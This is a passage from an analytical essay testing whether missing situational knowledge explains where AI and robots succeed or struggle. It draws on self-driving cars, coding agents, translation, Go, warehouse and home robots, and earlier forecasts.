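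The work per nine might not stay constant. In the power-law example with a tail exponent of 2, each extra nine took 100 times as much data. To keep that work constant, as in Karpathy's pattern, engineers would have to find and fix failures much more efficiently than by waiting for them to appear in the logs.

Freeways also support his view. They have no junctions and hardly any pedestrians, so a driver needs to know less about how people behave. Waymo still started on city streets, which suggests that missing knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. At the end of 2025, Brooks reported that its freeway trips around San Francisco were limited to certain stretches and to customers who had signed up for them. Failures can be more dangerous on a freeway, because a car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the energy it has at 25 mph and can't safely stop in its lane to ask for help. But Waymo later stopped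 driving on freeways after incidents involving closed lanes, so missing facts about the situation mattered too.

### Checking and data

Patel's account of training suggests that AI should do best where a program can check the answer. In software, tests can check whether code works, but few can check whether its documentation would help a colleague. The agents that METR studied did better on functionality than on documentation and style, though they had the same repository for both, which suggests that checking made a difference. But a project's style depends partly on what its maintainers want, so the two parts of the job also differ in the situational facts they require.

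Comparing languages is a better way to see the effect of the amount of data. BLOOM translated ambiguous English words much better into Spanish than into German, although the words require the same knowledge in both cases. Most of the difference is probably due to a shortage of German text in its training data.

Patel thinks data explains most of AI's recent progress. He cites an estimate that freely available models are only about four months behind the best private ones. He argues this is because competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but can't as easily copy its design and training methods. The small gap is only moderate evidence for his view, because methods also spread when researchers publish them or change employers.

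Driving is a counterexample. Tesla has far more driving data than Waymo, but Waymo ran a large driverless service first. Detailed maps and remote staff gave Waymo more external context, though some of its lead may come from lidar.

All of these explanations fit AI's success at Go. The board holds all the information, losing a practice game does no harm, the rules decide the winner, and a program can produce endless data by playing itself. Playing Go also requires no robot. AI's success at Go is therefore consistent with the rule but gives hardly any reason to prefer it to the other explanations.

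### Hardware, warehouses and homes

We can isolate the effect of hardware by comparing two robots that pick objects from the same jumbled pile with the same instructions. Brooks says suction grippers have become much better at this over eight years, while robot hands with fingers have improved very slowly, even with machine learning. Missing knowledge about the objects can't explain that difference.

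Remote control helps test whether hardware or software limits a robot, because a person takes the place of the software. Patel says people can learn to operate almost any robot arm within hours, so he blames slow progress in robotics on how inefficiently AI learns. If hardware were the only problem, a person at the controls would do no better than the software. But Brooks replies, in effect, that even remotely controlled robots aren't good enough. He describes humanoid robots that grip very slowly, run for minutes on a battery and need a person to pick them up when they fall. Better software could let a robot match its remote operator, but that operator would still be much slower than a person doing the task by hand.

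The usual comparison between warehouses and homes mixes several of these factors. A warehouse has a record of where things are, but it also has flat floors and trained staff. Brooks's company has mobile robots in warehouses and factories across North America, and he says they need no remote operators. The robots are designed so that anyone nearby can take hold of one and send it somewhere else, which lets staff supply a situational fact by pushing the robot.

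In a home, a wheeled robot may fail before it needs any facts about the household. Brooks credits Amazon's Astro and Matic's vacuum cleaner with impressive navigation, but neither can handle a step. It is therefore better to compare different jobs in the same home. Another company Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't have to know where the family keeps its glasses, can miss a corner without much harm, and needs no hands. Tidying the same room differs in all three ways, so the comparison still can't show how much of the difficulty of tidying comes from missing facts.

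### Forecasts and explanations after the fact

Versions of the rule stated in advance have a mixed record. Levy and Murnane were wrong about driving, but the task in their apple example has proved harder for machines than much expert thinking. Autor was right that simplified environments would let machines do work that seemed to require judgement. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell have so far been right about dexterity, but they were wrong about reasoning from background knowledge. Brooks correctly expected robots to take a long time to reach the home, though he attributes much of the delay to problems with forces, materials and design.

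The rule is much easier to fit to past successes than to use for prediction. In 1960, Bar-Hillel used this kind of reasoning to conclude that machines couldn't translate well, because they lacked knowledge that the text didn't supply. Translation now looks like a task whose input holds almost everything needed, since a language model can usually work out the meaning from the sentence and what it learned in pretraining. Knowledge that once counted as missing has become part of the system. If the rule allows knowledge to be reclassified this way after the fact, it can explain any success.

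To avoid this, a forecaster would have to list the situational facts a task needs, and who will supply them, before anyone knows the result. Hotel rooms and private homes would make a good comparison, because both contain beds, towels and glasses, and the same robot could work in either. But a hotel has hundreds of rooms with nearly the same layout and can write down where everything belongs, while each family has its own arrangement and changes it without telling anyone. If missing situational facts are a large part of the problem, robots should become reliable at tidying hotel rooms well before they can tidy homes.
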